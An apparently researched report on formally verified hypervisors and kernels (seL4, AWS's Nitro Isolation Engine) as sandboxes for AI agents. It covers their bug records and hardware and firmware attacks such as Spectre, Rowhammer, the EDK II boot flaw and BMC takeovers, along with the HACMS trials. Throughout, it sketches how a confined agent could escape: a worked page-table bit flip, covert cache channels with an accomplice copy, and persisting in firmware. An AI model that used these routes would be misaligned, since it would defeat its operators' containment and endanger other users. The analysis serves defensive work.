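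Outsiders still cannot confirm the central claim, that the engine's actual code satisfies the theorems, without the code, the specifications and the complete proof. In December 2025 Amazon promised customers access to the implementation so that they could evaluate it and the proofs, but six months later Saidi still described access for independent reviewers as a plan. Amazon Science reports that an ordinary laptop could check a version of the proof with a quarter of a million lines in half an hour. Reviewers would need much longer to decide whether the definitions match AWS's description of them.

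Earlier outside reviews do not fill the gap. The security company NCC Group examined the Nitro System in 2023, before AWS announced the engine. According to AWS, that review assessed claims about whether AWS staff can reach customers' data and whether the company controls and records administrative access. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), published by the security company Trail of Bits, says that users must assume the hypervisor behaves correctly. The proof gives them good reason to believe that it does, but for now they have to take AWS's word that the proof exists in the form described.

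Even if AWS published everything, customers would still have to trust that a given server runs a binary built from the verified code, because only AWS can inspect the software beneath the guest.

### Beyond small embedded devices

The table compares the systems, using seL4's 64-bit Arm version because it has the strongest proofs for virtual machines.

| System | Properties proved | Cores | Code covered | Deployment |
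|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 in hypervisor mode | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | One | C | Mainly embedded devices |
| CertiKOS | Functional correctness | Several | C and assembly | Research |
| SeKVM | Functional correctness of the core, integrity and confidentiality of virtual machines' data | Several | C and assembly in the core | Research |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality for the operations verified so far | 192 | μRust | AWS's Graviton5 machines |

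AWS runs the Nitro Isolation Engine on large commercial servers, under ordinary guest operating systems, for customers who may not know it is there. Until recently, a sceptic could accept everything about seL4's proofs and still object that verified isolation worked only on small, single-core devices. SeKVM partly answered this objection by showing that the method could work on server hardware, but it was a research system. Now that AWS has deployed the Nitro engine commercially, the general form of the objection can no longer be defended.

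Eight virtual machines on a Graviton5 chip could have up to 24 cores each, whereas the eight agents in the earlier example had to share one of the 64 cores on a verified seL4 server. Meta has agreed to deploy tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for its AI agents, according to InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026), and even ten million would fill about 52,000 chips. Operators don't need a large budget to try Graviton5, since InfoQ reports that M9g machines cost 9% more than the previous generation and are about 25% faster.

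The objection still holds in narrower forms. The engine runs only on AWS's own Arm processors, so it can't help an operator who uses x86 servers or needs to keep an agent on premises. The M9g and M9gd machines also have no GPU, so the machine that runs the agent's model needs another form of isolation.

Operators can also end up without the verified hypervisor by choosing the wrong machine type. On November 9, 2026, AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes, which give each container its own small virtual machine and kernel. They suit agents that write and run their own code. *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) reports that they are available on most Nitro System machine types. Only the Graviton5 machines have the verified engine, so a sandbox on any other type relies on the older, unverified hypervisor. On every type, the operator still has to restrict the agent's network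 access separately.

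## Bugs found in and around verified systems

If the seL4 proofs hold, bugs should appear only in the parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover. Readers can check this against the notes for each kernel release, where the seL4 Foundation lists the fixes it considers relevant to security, rates the severity of each bug, and explains which builds had it and who could have exploited it.

### Seven security fixes in two years

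Versions 13 to 16 came out between July 2024 and July 2026. The table sorts their security fixes by where the defect was. "Assumed code" means the parts of a verified configuration that the proofs assume are correct, such as cache management.

| Version | Defect | Severity | Builds affected | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Crash when an interrupt goes to a virtual processor with no thread attached | Critical | Arm, multicore with virtual machines | Unverified configuration |
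| 13 | Crash during cache maintenance on a page without write access | Critical | 64-bit Arm without hypervisor mode | Unverified configuration |
| 13 | Old contents of cleared memory still visible to reads that bypass the cache | Medium | Some Arm platforms | Assumed code |
| 14 | Crash caused by faulty records of virtual processors | Critical | x86 with virtual machines | Unverified configuration |
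| 16 | Crash during cache maintenance on a page that is no longer mapped | Critical | 32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode, including verified builds | Assumed code |
| 16 | Virtual machine escape | Critical | 64-bit x86 with virtual machines | Unverified configuration |
| 16 | Register shared by accident between virtual machines | Medium | Arm in hypervisor mode, including verified builds | Assumed code |

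None of the seven defects was in proved code. Four of the five critical defects could crash the whole system, and the fifth could give an attacker control of it. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) lists no security fixes, and Lyons, McLeod and colleagues describe the release's fixes as minor in *seL4/seL4* (2026).

The cleared-memory defect is the hardest to classify. The kernel fills a page with zeros before reusing it, but on some Arm platforms it did not write those zeros all the way from the processor's cache to main memory. A program that bypassed the cache could still read the page's old contents. The seL4 Foundation acknowledged that this "breaks functional correctness" in one sense. The theorem still holds, because its model of the machine has no caches, so a cleared page in the model is immediately clear to every reader. The Foundation did not say whether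 verified builds had the problem.

It described the defect as hard to exploit, because a secure system should not reuse memory across a security boundary. But an operator who runs one agent after another on the same machine may well want to reuse memory this way, and would then rely on the kernel to clear it properly.

The release notes also offer something close to a controlled experiment, because the same project maintains the proved and unproved parts of the kernel, in the same language and with the same review habits. Bugs of the kinds that functional correctness excludes keep appearing in the unproved parts, so careful programming alone evidently doesn't keep them out of seL4. The first crash in the table was a null dereference. Version 13 also fixed a use of a scheduling context after the kernel had freed it, on multicore builds, and version 14 fixed a similar error with virtual processors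 on x86. The Foundation listed both among its ordinary changes, so a count of seven security fixes is low.

People extending the proofs found some of the bugs that were fixed. According to the seL4 Foundation, Ryan Barry was working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm when he found that the kernel could undo a VMM's changes to a virtual machine's timer registers. Alison Felizzi found the same bug independently. The proofs for the MCS configuration exposed some of the bugs fixed in version 16.

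### The three defects in version 16

The virtual machine escape was the most serious of the seven. When seL4 on an x86 processor starts or resumes a virtual machine, the attempt can fail because part of the machine's saved state is invalid. Control then returns to the kernel, which has to recover. In versions 13 to 15, a malicious VMM working with a malicious guest could make the kernel jump to an address of their choice during this recovery. The seL4 Foundation confirms that they could then run any code with full privilege.

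No proof covers x86 builds with virtual machines, so the escape did not violate any of the proofs' assumptions. Even a proof of that configuration might not have revealed the bug, because the faulty function contains assembly, which the existing seL4 proofs assume to be correct. The bug affected only 64-bit guests, which seL4 began supporting in version 13. It seems to have been introduced with that support, and it remained for two years.

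To trigger the bug, an agent inside the virtual machine would first have had to take over its virtual machine monitor (VMM). seL4 runs the VMM in user mode, so taking it over should give an attacker very little access beyond the virtual machine it serves, but this bug removed that second barrier.

Verified builds were also affected by the cache-maintenance crash. Programs such as device drivers sometimes ask the kernel to write cached data back to main memory, or to discard it, so that a device and the processor read the same contents. On 32-bit Arm, a program could keep a capability for a page after its mapping was removed, and the capability still recorded the page's old virtual address. If the program then requested cache maintenance, the kernel used that address without checking it, which caused a fault in kernel code and crashed the system.

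The proof assumed that the kernel manages caches correctly, which turned out to be false. The model has no caches, so a cache operation cannot cause a fault in it, and the proof did not require the missing check. The C code could therefore match its specification and still crash the machine.

Every earlier version of seL4 had this bug. The code has been public since July 2014, so anyone could have found the bug for twelve years. Version 13 fixed a closely related crash on 64-bit Arm. The Foundation correctly stated that the 64-bit bug did not affect 32-bit builds, but the 32-bit code had its own variant, which remained for another two years. An agent good at finding bugs could exploit this sort of pattern by using each published fix as a hint about where to look for others.

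A program could cause the crash only if it had the authority to rearrange its own page tables. Microkit and CAmkES, two frameworks for building seL4 systems from a fixed set of components, do not give components that authority. Builds in hypervisor mode did not have the bug, so an agent in a virtual machine could not have used it. The crash would stop the agent, the monitor and every other program on the machine, but it would not let the agent escape.

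The third defect involved PAR_EL1, a register where an Arm processor stores the result of an address translation requested by a guest's kernel. seL4 failed to save and restore this register when it switched between virtual machines. If seL4 switched from guest A to guest B before A had read its result, and B then requested a translation of its own, A would read B's result when it resumed.

The defect violated the assumption that the code for switching between programs is correct. The Foundation rated it as medium because the damage was limited to that register. Guest A could not have used the wrong value to reach B's memory, because every address a guest uses goes through page tables that seL4 controls. But the register may have given two guests a way to signal to each other without permission, similar to the leak Anna Lyons found in an earlier verified build.

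Of the seven defects, only the register leak certainly affected the build with the strongest proofs for virtual machines, which is 64-bit Arm in hypervisor mode on one core. The cleared-memory defect may also have affected it. Neither gave an agent a known way to escape. An operator who had chosen x86 for convenience would have been exposed to the defect that did allow an escape.

### Anthropic's audit

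In autumn 2026 the seL4 Foundation released version 17 of seL4 after an audit of code that is part of verified configurations but not covered by the proofs. The release also fixed bugs in unverified configurations. In its announcement, the Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting "a number of these issues", described some of the changes as relevant to security, and urged users to upgrade.

The audit supports the inevitable-bug argument for the unproved code. It found bugs seventeen years after the first proof, even though the Foundation's people had already reviewed the assumed code by hand. The audit does not rule out further bugs, and as with OpenAI's search of Linux, a stronger model may find more.

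The audit is much less informative about the proved code. The Foundation's announcement mentions no defect there, but it describes the audit as covering the parts that the proofs make no guarantees about. How far a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to find a bug if one existed. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the proved code has a serious flaw, and d the probability that the search would find such a flaw. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

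q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

Suppose, for illustration, that the proved code had a 10% chance of containing a flaw before the audit (q = 10%). If the searchers never looked at that code, d is zero and the probability stays at 10%. If they had a 50% chance of finding any flaw and found none, the probability falls to about 5%. If d is 90%, it falls to about 1%. Nobody outside the audit can say which of these cases is closest.

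A search of the proved C code could find a departure from the specification only if a stated assumption were false or Isabelle had accepted a bad proof, and either would be a major discovery. The search might more plausibly find that the specification permits something dangerous, but the model would then need to judge what users want instead of looking for a crash.

Anthropic's models can find serious flaws in kernels. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94% as real, though Anthropic sent most of its reports straight to maintainers without this check. The published cases include flaws in Linux that give a local user control of the machine, one in FreeBSD that lets an attacker run code remotely, and one in Firecracker, Amazon's VMM for small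 virtual machines, that let a guest make the host write outside the intended memory. seL4 is not among the published cases, but this is weak evidence that the models found no flaws in it, because Anthropic withholds a project's name until the period for fixing the flaw has ended.

### Compilers, distributed systems and libraries

Researchers have tested other verified software more evenly than they have tested seL4. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the tests behind the seL4 team's figure of 325 compiler defects. Yang and colleagues used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the printed output. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

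"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. It also reports bugs in CompCert, which has a correctness proof, but these were in different parts of the compiler. One was in the front end, which reads the source code and which the developers had not yet verified. The front end mishandled C's rules for converting between integer types, so CompCert produced a wrong program without any warning.

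Another problem came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. When a function starts, it sets aside memory for its local variables, and the instruction for doing so stores the size in a signed 16-bit field, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. In one test CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432 in that field. The model did not limit the value in this field, so the proof allowed the instruction. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected it. As with seL4's cache-maintenance crash, the proof was valid for a model that left out a rule of the real hardware.

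Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, which rewrite a program to make it faster. They found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested. They spent about six years of processor time testing the version of CompCert then in development without finding a program it compiled incorrectly.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are research systems that keep data consistent across several computers, with machine-checked proofs of the protocols the computers use to agree. By reading the code and testing it, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

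- Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network, the disk and the operating system. For example, a Verdi server that crashed while saving a snapshot of its data could lose the data.
- Three were in specifications, which did not require everything that users would expect.
- Two were in the verification tools, and could make a tool accept an incorrect program.

The last two kinds of bug can undermine a proof's guarantee even when the connecting code is correct. No one has yet reported a case of seL4's tools accepting a false proof. Its proof assistant has a smaller trusted core than the tools used to verify IronFleet, which depend on a large automatic solver and a build system.

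The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols themselves, but found none. Such protocols are easy to get wrong because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all.

More recent cases from verified libraries look similar. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, a library with verified implementations of cryptographic algorithms, gave wrong results on some Arm processors. The cause was an unverified substitute for a processor instruction that those chips lacked. In 2026 Kiran Gopinathan used an AI agent to test lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean, and found two bugs in more than 100 million test runs. One was in the library's archive-reading code, which had no proof. The other was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. The tests found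 no memory errors in the verified compression code.

### Whether anyone has looked hard enough

All the bugs in these records are next to the proved code, not in it. A sceptic could answer that people look for bugs where they expect to find them, and a researcher who knows that a proof covers most of the kernel will spend time on the rest.

A rough calculation for seL4 shows how large this effect would have to be. The kernel has about 8,500 to 10,500 lines of proved code, roughly six times its 1,540 lines of assembly and boot code. The table lists three defects in assumed code. If people had found bugs in the proved code at the same rate per line, they would have found between 16 and 20. With 16 expected, the chance of finding none is e^−16, about one in nine million.

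If the proved code is just as faulty but people have examined it less, the expected number of defects found in it has to fall to 3 for there to be a 5% chance of finding none, since e^−3 is about 5%. Each proved line would then have received about a sixth as much attention as each assumed line. This is quite possible, because the Foundation publishes a list of what the proofs assume and aimed both version 16 and version 17 at that code. The calculation is also crude, because three defects are a small sample, some hardware-facing code may fall outside the 1,540 lines, and such code is probably harder than average to get right.

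Scrutiny of seL4 seems to have been thin in general. The cache-maintenance crash went unnoticed for twelve years. The faulty records of virtual processors on x86 remained from version 4 to version 13, until Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality reported and fixed them. Outside reviewers have at least looked at some of the code that the proofs assume is correct. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported two possible problems in the code that manages the TLB, and the Foundation cleaned up both, although it believed that neither caused an error in practice.

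The compiler study's results are much harder to explain by lack of scrutiny. Every program that CompCert compiles passes through the unverified front end and then the verified passes, so Csmith's test programs exercised both. They exposed bugs in the front end but none in the verified passes, although they did expose bugs in the corresponding passes of every other compiler. Fonseca and colleagues chose which parts to examine, but they deliberately searched the protocols and still found no bugs there.

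These two studies are good evidence that a proof removes the bugs it is meant to remove, but they are not direct evidence about seL4, and neither involved an attacker as capable as a 2026 model. A better test would be to give such a model all of seL4, with the proved C code marked as the target, and publish the result and the effort spent. Planting a few artificial bugs in a copy of the same code and counting how many the model found would give an estimate of d. At the cost per line of OpenAI's Linux run, searching all 12,000 lines of seL4 would cost about $5,200, and even a search a hundred times as thorough would cost about half a million dollars.

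## Attacks on the hardware and firmware beneath a correct kernel

Even a perfect search of seL4's code would miss flaws in the chips that run it and in the firmware that starts them. Some hardware flaws let a program learn something it has no authority to learn (a leak), while others let it change memory it has no authority to change (corruption). Corruption of the kernel's memory can end isolation outright. A leak changes nothing by itself, so it helps an agent only if the machine holds useful secrets or a program outside the sandbox is receiving the information.

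### Leaks through caches and speculation

Every core keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. A read takes about a nanosecond from the nearest cache but can take a hundred from main memory, a difference that any program with a clock can measure. Sison illustrates the simplest timing channel with two programs that share a cache. The first fills part of the cache with its own data and waits while the second runs. If the first then finds its data slow to read, the second must have displaced it by using memory that maps to the same part of the cache. When the second program's memory accesses depend on a secret, such as an encryption key, the first learns something about that secret. seL4's confidentiality theorem does not rule this out, because its model leaves out time.

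Spectre, which Paul Kocher and colleagues made public in January 2018, extends the leak to memory that a correct program never reads. It exploits speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by predicting how a check will turn out and continuing, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Suppose a program asks the kernel for entry 1,000 of a 16-entry table. A correct kernel checks the number and refuses, but a processor that predicts the check will pass may read whatever lies at that position, and use the value, before it reaches the refusal. It then restores the registers and memory but not the cache, where a trace of the value remains. Sison (2026) notes in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that Spectre extracts data through this kind of timing channel. The proof that the kernel never reads outside a table holds for every instruction that takes effect, but it doesn't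 cover instructions that the processor starts and then abandons.

Moritz Lipp and colleagues published Meltdown at the same time. Many Intel processors let a user program briefly use data from kernel memory before the hardware's privilege check took effect, and Lipp and colleagues used this flaw to read kernel memory at about 500 kilobytes a second. The attack did not depend on any check in the kernel's code, so seL4 needed protection too. Its developers added an x86 build option that leaves only a small part of the kernel's memory mapped while user programs run. Intel has since fixed Meltdown in hardware, but Spectre is harder to remove because fast processors depend on guessing.

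In 2025, Jean-Claude Graf and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated VMScape, an attack in which a program inside a virtual machine reads the memory of QEMU, the VMM on the host. It affects AMD's Zen processors from the first generation to the fifth, and some older Intel ones. On a Zen 4 processor, it leaked 32 bytes a second. The attack works because the processor does not properly separate branch predictions learned in the guest from those used in the host. Linux now clears these predictions before it returns to the VMM. An seL4 system also runs its VMM in user mode, so on an affected processor its kernel would have to clear them too.

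Mathé Hertogh and colleagues at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam combined an Intel flaw from 2018 with a Spectre weakness to attack real clouds. On Google's cloud, they obtained the private key of a web server in another virtual machine. On AWS, they obtained only non-sensitive data about the host, because the hypervisor keeps customers' data out of the memory such an attack can reach.

### What a leak is worth to an agent

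The rate of a leak determines what an agent can steal. The table uses the figures for VMScape and Meltdown. It leaves out the time needed to locate the secret, which can be much longer than the time needed to leak it.

| Secret | Size | At 32 bytes a second | At 500 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 1 second | Under a millisecond |
| Page of memory | 4 KB | About 2 minutes | 8 milliseconds |
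| Large model's weights | 1 TB | About 1,000 years | 23 days |

The slow leak is still dangerous if the host holds a key or password. An agent that obtains the operator's password for another server can log in as the operator even if the kernel has no bugs. The weights are much safer from the slow leak, and running the model on a different machine puts them out of reach altogether.

An agent without a network connection can also use a timing channel to send a message out of its sandbox. The agent varies its own use of the cache, and a program outside the sandbox reads the message by timing its own accesses. This covert channel requires an accomplice on the same machine, perhaps another copy of the agent with network access. A leak gives the agent very little if the operator keeps secrets and possible accomplices off the machine. A cloud provider can't do this as easily, because each customer's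 data must be kept secret from all the others.

### Corruption of memory

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. If a program accesses one row very often, it can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect now known as Rowhammer. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues caused such flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

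One flip can be enough to defeat a verified kernel. Take the earlier machine, where seL4 occupies physical memory between 1 and 2 MB and the agent's virtual machine has the range from 1,024 to 2,048 MB. Page tables refer to memory by page number, and each page is 4 KB. The entry for the agent's page at 1,025.5 MB therefore contains the number

262,528 = 2^18 + 384.

If the bit worth 2^18 flips from 1 to 0, the entry contains 384 and points to the page at 1.5 MB, which is inside the kernel. The agent can then overwrite part of the kernel with ordinary instructions, and the hardware allows it because the page table does. The integrity theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that memory behaves normally.

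Attacks on page tables have worked in practice. Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google used Rowhammer in 2015 to gain kernel privileges on a Linux laptop. Memory manufacturers then added countermeasures, but in September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google got past them with an attack called Phoenix. They flipped bits in all 15 SK Hynix DDR5 modules they tested and took control of a desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds. Also in 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits in the graphics memory of an Nvidia A6000 and reduced the accuracy of an AI model on the card from 80% to below 1%.

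Servers usually have error-correcting memory, which repairs one wrong bit in a word and detects two. Lucian Cojocar and colleagues showed in 2019 that three or more can pass unnoticed, so error correction makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. An agent that tries to flip bits will probably cause a burst of corrected errors or a crash before it succeeds, which gives operators a warning. In a newer version of the DDR5 standard, the memory chip counts how often each row is accessed so that it can refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. This addresses the cause more directly, but operators have to buy memory and processors that support it.

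The hardware that confines devices can also fail. In February 2026, a record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) described a flaw in AMD's EPYC 9005 server processors. Their firmware did not fully flush the IOMMU, which put the confidentiality and integrity of guests' memory at risk. An IOMMU stores recent translations, as the TLB does, and a stale one can let a device reach memory that its current table does not permit. The condition T(d) ⊆ M(v) may then hold for the table but not for the device. The flaw is in SEV, a feature that protects guests from their host, so it matters more for protecting customers' data than for confining an agent. AMD has issued a fix, and the record lists no exploitation.

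Memory corruption by a confined agent is more dangerous than a leak because one successful attack may be enough for the agent to escape, without a stolen secret or an accomplice. Removing passwords from the machine does not prevent this. The operator needs memory that resists bit flips or a barrier outside the machine.

### Time protection for seL4

An operating system that controls which memory each program can use may still let programs affect one another's speed. Ge, Yarom and colleagues argued in *Time Protection* (2019) that the operating system should prevent this too, and built a version of seL4 that does. This version divides the larger caches between security domains (groups of programs to be kept apart), resets the smaller caches at every switch between domains, and makes each switch take a fixed time.

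To divide a cache, the kernel relies on the fact that a page's physical address determines where in the cache its data can go. Pages that compete for the same places have the same "colour". In a simple cache,

number of colours = cache size / (ways × page size),

where the number of ways is how many pieces of data with the same cache position can be in the cache at once. A 1 MB cache with 16 ways and 4 KB pages has 16 colours. If the agent gets only pages of the first eight colours and everyone else gets the other eight, the agent's data can never displace theirs. Each side has only half the cache, and the operator has to give up the 2 MB pages that hypervisors often use for speed, since one such page contains every colour. The kernel's own code also leaves traces in the cache, so each domain gets its own copy of the kernel in pages of its own colours.

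Colouring doesn't work for the small caches and prediction tables inside a core, so the kernel flushes them, resetting them to a fixed state before the next domain runs. But the time this takes can depend on what the previous domain did. Suppose flushing takes 10 microseconds if the agent has changed little data and 40 if it has changed a lot. The agent could then send a 0 or a 1 by choosing how much data to change. The kernel therefore pads the switch, waiting until 40 microseconds have passed in both cases. A rare case that took 45 microseconds would still be visible, so the padding has to cover the worst case. Finding the worst case takes the kind of timing analysis that Sillitoe is reviving.

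On a set of standard benchmarks, the average slowdown was about 1% on an Arm processor and 3% on an x86 processor. These figures are for fairly small systems that take turns on the hardware, and a busy server that switches often or needs its whole cache could slow down more.

Time protection works only if the kernel can divide or reset every piece of hardware state that domains share, and Ge and colleagues found that existing processors only partly met this requirement. Nils Wistoff and colleagues added hardware support for resetting the state inside a RISC-V core, and the seL4 team ported time protection to it. The connection between cores and memory is a harder problem. Its bandwidth is limited, so a program can tell when another is using it heavily. According to the slides for the talk *security needs a better hardware software contract* (2019), this contention generally reveals no data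 or addresses and works only as a covert channel, but hardware of the time offered no effective defence. An operator can avoid the contention by running one domain at a time across the whole machine, but this greatly reduces performance.

Nobody has finished a proof that time protection works. The first plan was to record every address the kernel touches while it works for a domain. If TA is that set and A(Q) is the set of addresses that the policy gives to domain Q, the kernel would have to satisfy

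TA ⊆ A(Q)

whenever it acts for Q. The kernel's activity would then affect only Q's part of the cache. The difficulty was that many existing seL4 proofs rely on an operation changing nothing, and the record itself now changed in more than 125 places. Sison reports that over 685 proofs were still broken after his group had repaired others, and that was only at the level of the abstract specification. The C code touches further addresses that the specification doesn't mention.

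His group dropped the plan. It now fixes the permitted addresses in advance and is proving the invariant that no reference in the kernel's objects points outside them. Because the set of addresses never changes, the old proofs need less repair. As of September 2026, the proof for the abstract specification on RISC-V was in progress, and the connection to the C code was incomplete. Operators can use time protection based on the experimental evidence, but the confidentiality theorem does not yet cover it.

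The first goal also rules out all communication between domains, whereas a useful sandbox has to let results out. Suppose the agent writes its results to a page of shared memory and a monitor in another domain reads them. Information should flow only from the agent to the monitor. But the monitor's reads displace some of the agent's data from the cache, so the agent can learn which parts of its results the monitor looked at. According to Sison, preventing this requires a way to flush just the shared page from the larger cache. On hardware that can't do this, the kernel can copy the results between separate buffers during the switch. Varun Sethu, a student in the group, found that copying removes the channel.

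### Firmware before and beneath the kernel

Firmware is the software that a manufacturer installs to start and manage a machine. It runs before the kernel, and some of it keeps running with more privilege than the kernel. Most PCs and servers use firmware that follows the UEFI standard. When Matrosov and Pagani (2026) of the security company Binarly translated one laptop's UEFI firmware back into C, they counted 7.1 million lines, compared with 6.5 million for a Linux kernel in its default configuration. Their method differs from counting original source code, but the firmware is still hundreds of times the size of seL4.

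Much of the world's UEFI firmware contains code from the open-source project EDK II. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) described a flaw in the part of EDK II that lets a machine load its operating system over a network. A length-handling mistake dating from April 2008 lets an oversized error message overwrite the firmware's memory. Faisal's *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (2026) reports that maintainers missed the mistake through four revisions of the code, and that security auditors and automated tests missed it too. The package containing the code has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

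An attacker needs no password but must be on the same local network while the machine boots over that network, which takes seconds to a few minutes. Causing a crash is easy, but running code also requires knowing the exact firmware build. Google's researchers ran code this way in a laboratory and started an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot was on. Secure Boot should allow only software with an approved signature to start, but it is part of the firmware the attacker has taken over.

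An agent in a virtual machine cannot use this flaw against its own host, because the host has already started. The agent could use it against a neighbouring server if its sandbox allowed it to send packets on the local network. A verified kernel on that server would not help, because the firmware runs first and can alter the kernel before loading it. The simplest protection is to block the agent from the network that the servers boot from, or to turn network booting off.

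The repair shows how slowly fixes reach firmware. Google's AI system found the flaw in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September from the source code alone. The EDK II project merged a fix on October 15 and published a warning a week later. HPE's corrected firmware is dated November 11 to 13, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), and Anthropic expects the full process to take months. Manufacturers have to build and test new firmware for each hardware model, and operators then have to restart their servers.

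During that time an attacker can use the published fix as a guide to the bug it repairs, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported on December 2 that exploit code was already public, though nobody had reported a real attack. A fix may also leave the old software usable. In 2026 CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, described vulnerable bootloaders that Secure Boot still accepted on fully patched machines because nobody had revoked their signatures.

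Servers also contain a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, through which administrators can restart or reinstall the machine remotely. It works regardless of which kernel the server runs, so an agent that can reach the controller and take it over does not need to attack the kernel. In August 2026 the company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Lenovo and others, and found 86,000 of the devices exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. ServerNews' *Уязвимости BMC не устраняются более десяти лет* (2026) reports that some older flaws had been public for over ten years.

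### Dedicated machines, simpler processors and verified hardware

A dedicated machine is currently the most practical response. If one agent has a server to itself, with no passwords on it and no other customers, leaks have little value and covert channels have no receiver. The agent may still corrupt the kernel, so the operator should put the most important barrier on a second machine that filters the agent's network traffic. The agent cannot run code there, so it has far less opportunity to time the caches or corrupt the memory. This also suits seL4 today, since filtering traffic may need only one core and a few small drivers. After each agent finishes, the operator should check or replace the first machine's firmware, in case the agent altered it to survive a reinstallation.

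Simpler processors avoid some of the leaks. Arm's Cortex-A53, for example, does so little speculative work that Arm lists it as unaffected by Spectre and Meltdown. It is the main processor on the i.MX8MM board, one of the small boards with a verified seL4 configuration. Such a processor is far slower than a server chip, which matters little for a network filter but a lot for an agent that compiles large programs. It still needs time protection because it has caches, and it remains open to Rowhammer because it uses ordinary memory.

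Formal methods can extend to the hardware. The Arm and RISC-V specifications describe what each instruction does but not how long it takes, so even a processor that matched its specification could leak information through timing. Proofs about the circuit can cover timing as well. In 2022 Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT verified the circuits and software of several small security devices. They showed that the devices' outputs reveal nothing beyond what the specification allows, even to an observer who measures every clock cycle. Each device did one simple job on a very small processor. A server chip with dozens of cores that execute instructions speculatively is much harder to verify, and its manufacturer would have to cooperate.

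Such proofs assume that a stored bit keeps its value until the circuit changes it, and Rowhammer physically violates that assumption. Dickson's objection to guarantees about the physical world therefore applies fully. Manufacturers can measure how many accesses to a memory row its neighbours withstand and refresh them well before that number, but whether the margin is safe depends on measurements of real chips.

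## Attack trials and the unproved software above the kernel

From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, in which professional hackers attacked complete vehicles, including two aircraft that ran seL4. In one test, the attackers were in a position much like that of a confined agent. They started with full control of a virtual machine, and they tried and failed to get out of it. The kernel was partly responsible for that result, but so were the drivers, monitors and settings around it, most of which had no proof.

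### The HACMS trials

The first aircraft was a hobbyist's quadcopter and the second was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Each had a flight computer that kept it stable and a mission computer that communicated with the ground station and ran a camera. Researchers rebuilt the software in three 18-month phases, according to Fisher, Launchbury and Richards in *The HACMS program* (2017). A separate group of attackers, the Red Team, assessed the original vehicles and the new versions after each phase. The Red Team came from Draper Laboratory, the security company Assured Information Security and Oxford University, according to Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017).

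The attackers had the source code, the compiled programs and all the design documents. They even attended design meetings, as Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program*.

| Trial | Starting point | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Remote | Six weeks | Attackers took over both aircraft |
| Phase 1, quadcopter without seL4 | Remote | Six weeks | No break-in |
| Phase 2, both aircraft with seL4 | Remote, then root in the Linux partition | Six weeks | No break-in and no escape from the partition |
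| February 2017, helicopter in flight | Root in the camera's virtual machine, and a malicious USB device | One flight | Some subsystems compromised, flight unaffected |

*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the helicopter's original software lasted less than an hour under attack. By the second phase, seL4 divided the mission computer into one partition for security-critical code and another for Linux and the camera software. The Red Team had root access to Linux, so it could run any code there. During a flight, it attacked the quadcopter from inside the Linux partition and destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft kept flying normally.

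In the helicopter's flight tests, a virus on the USB device was meant to disable the camera, and malicious camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Neither attack worked against the final software. People were on board during the February 2017 flight, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the safety pilot never touched the controls.

The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and the encryption unbreakable, so attacks on either were out of scope. Cofer and colleagues also did not try to stop an attacker from jamming the radio or stealing an authorised user's identity, because they saw no way to do so. When the sandboxed program is an agent, the exclusion of hardware attacks matters most, because the agent can attempt Rowhammer or a timing attack from inside its virtual machine.

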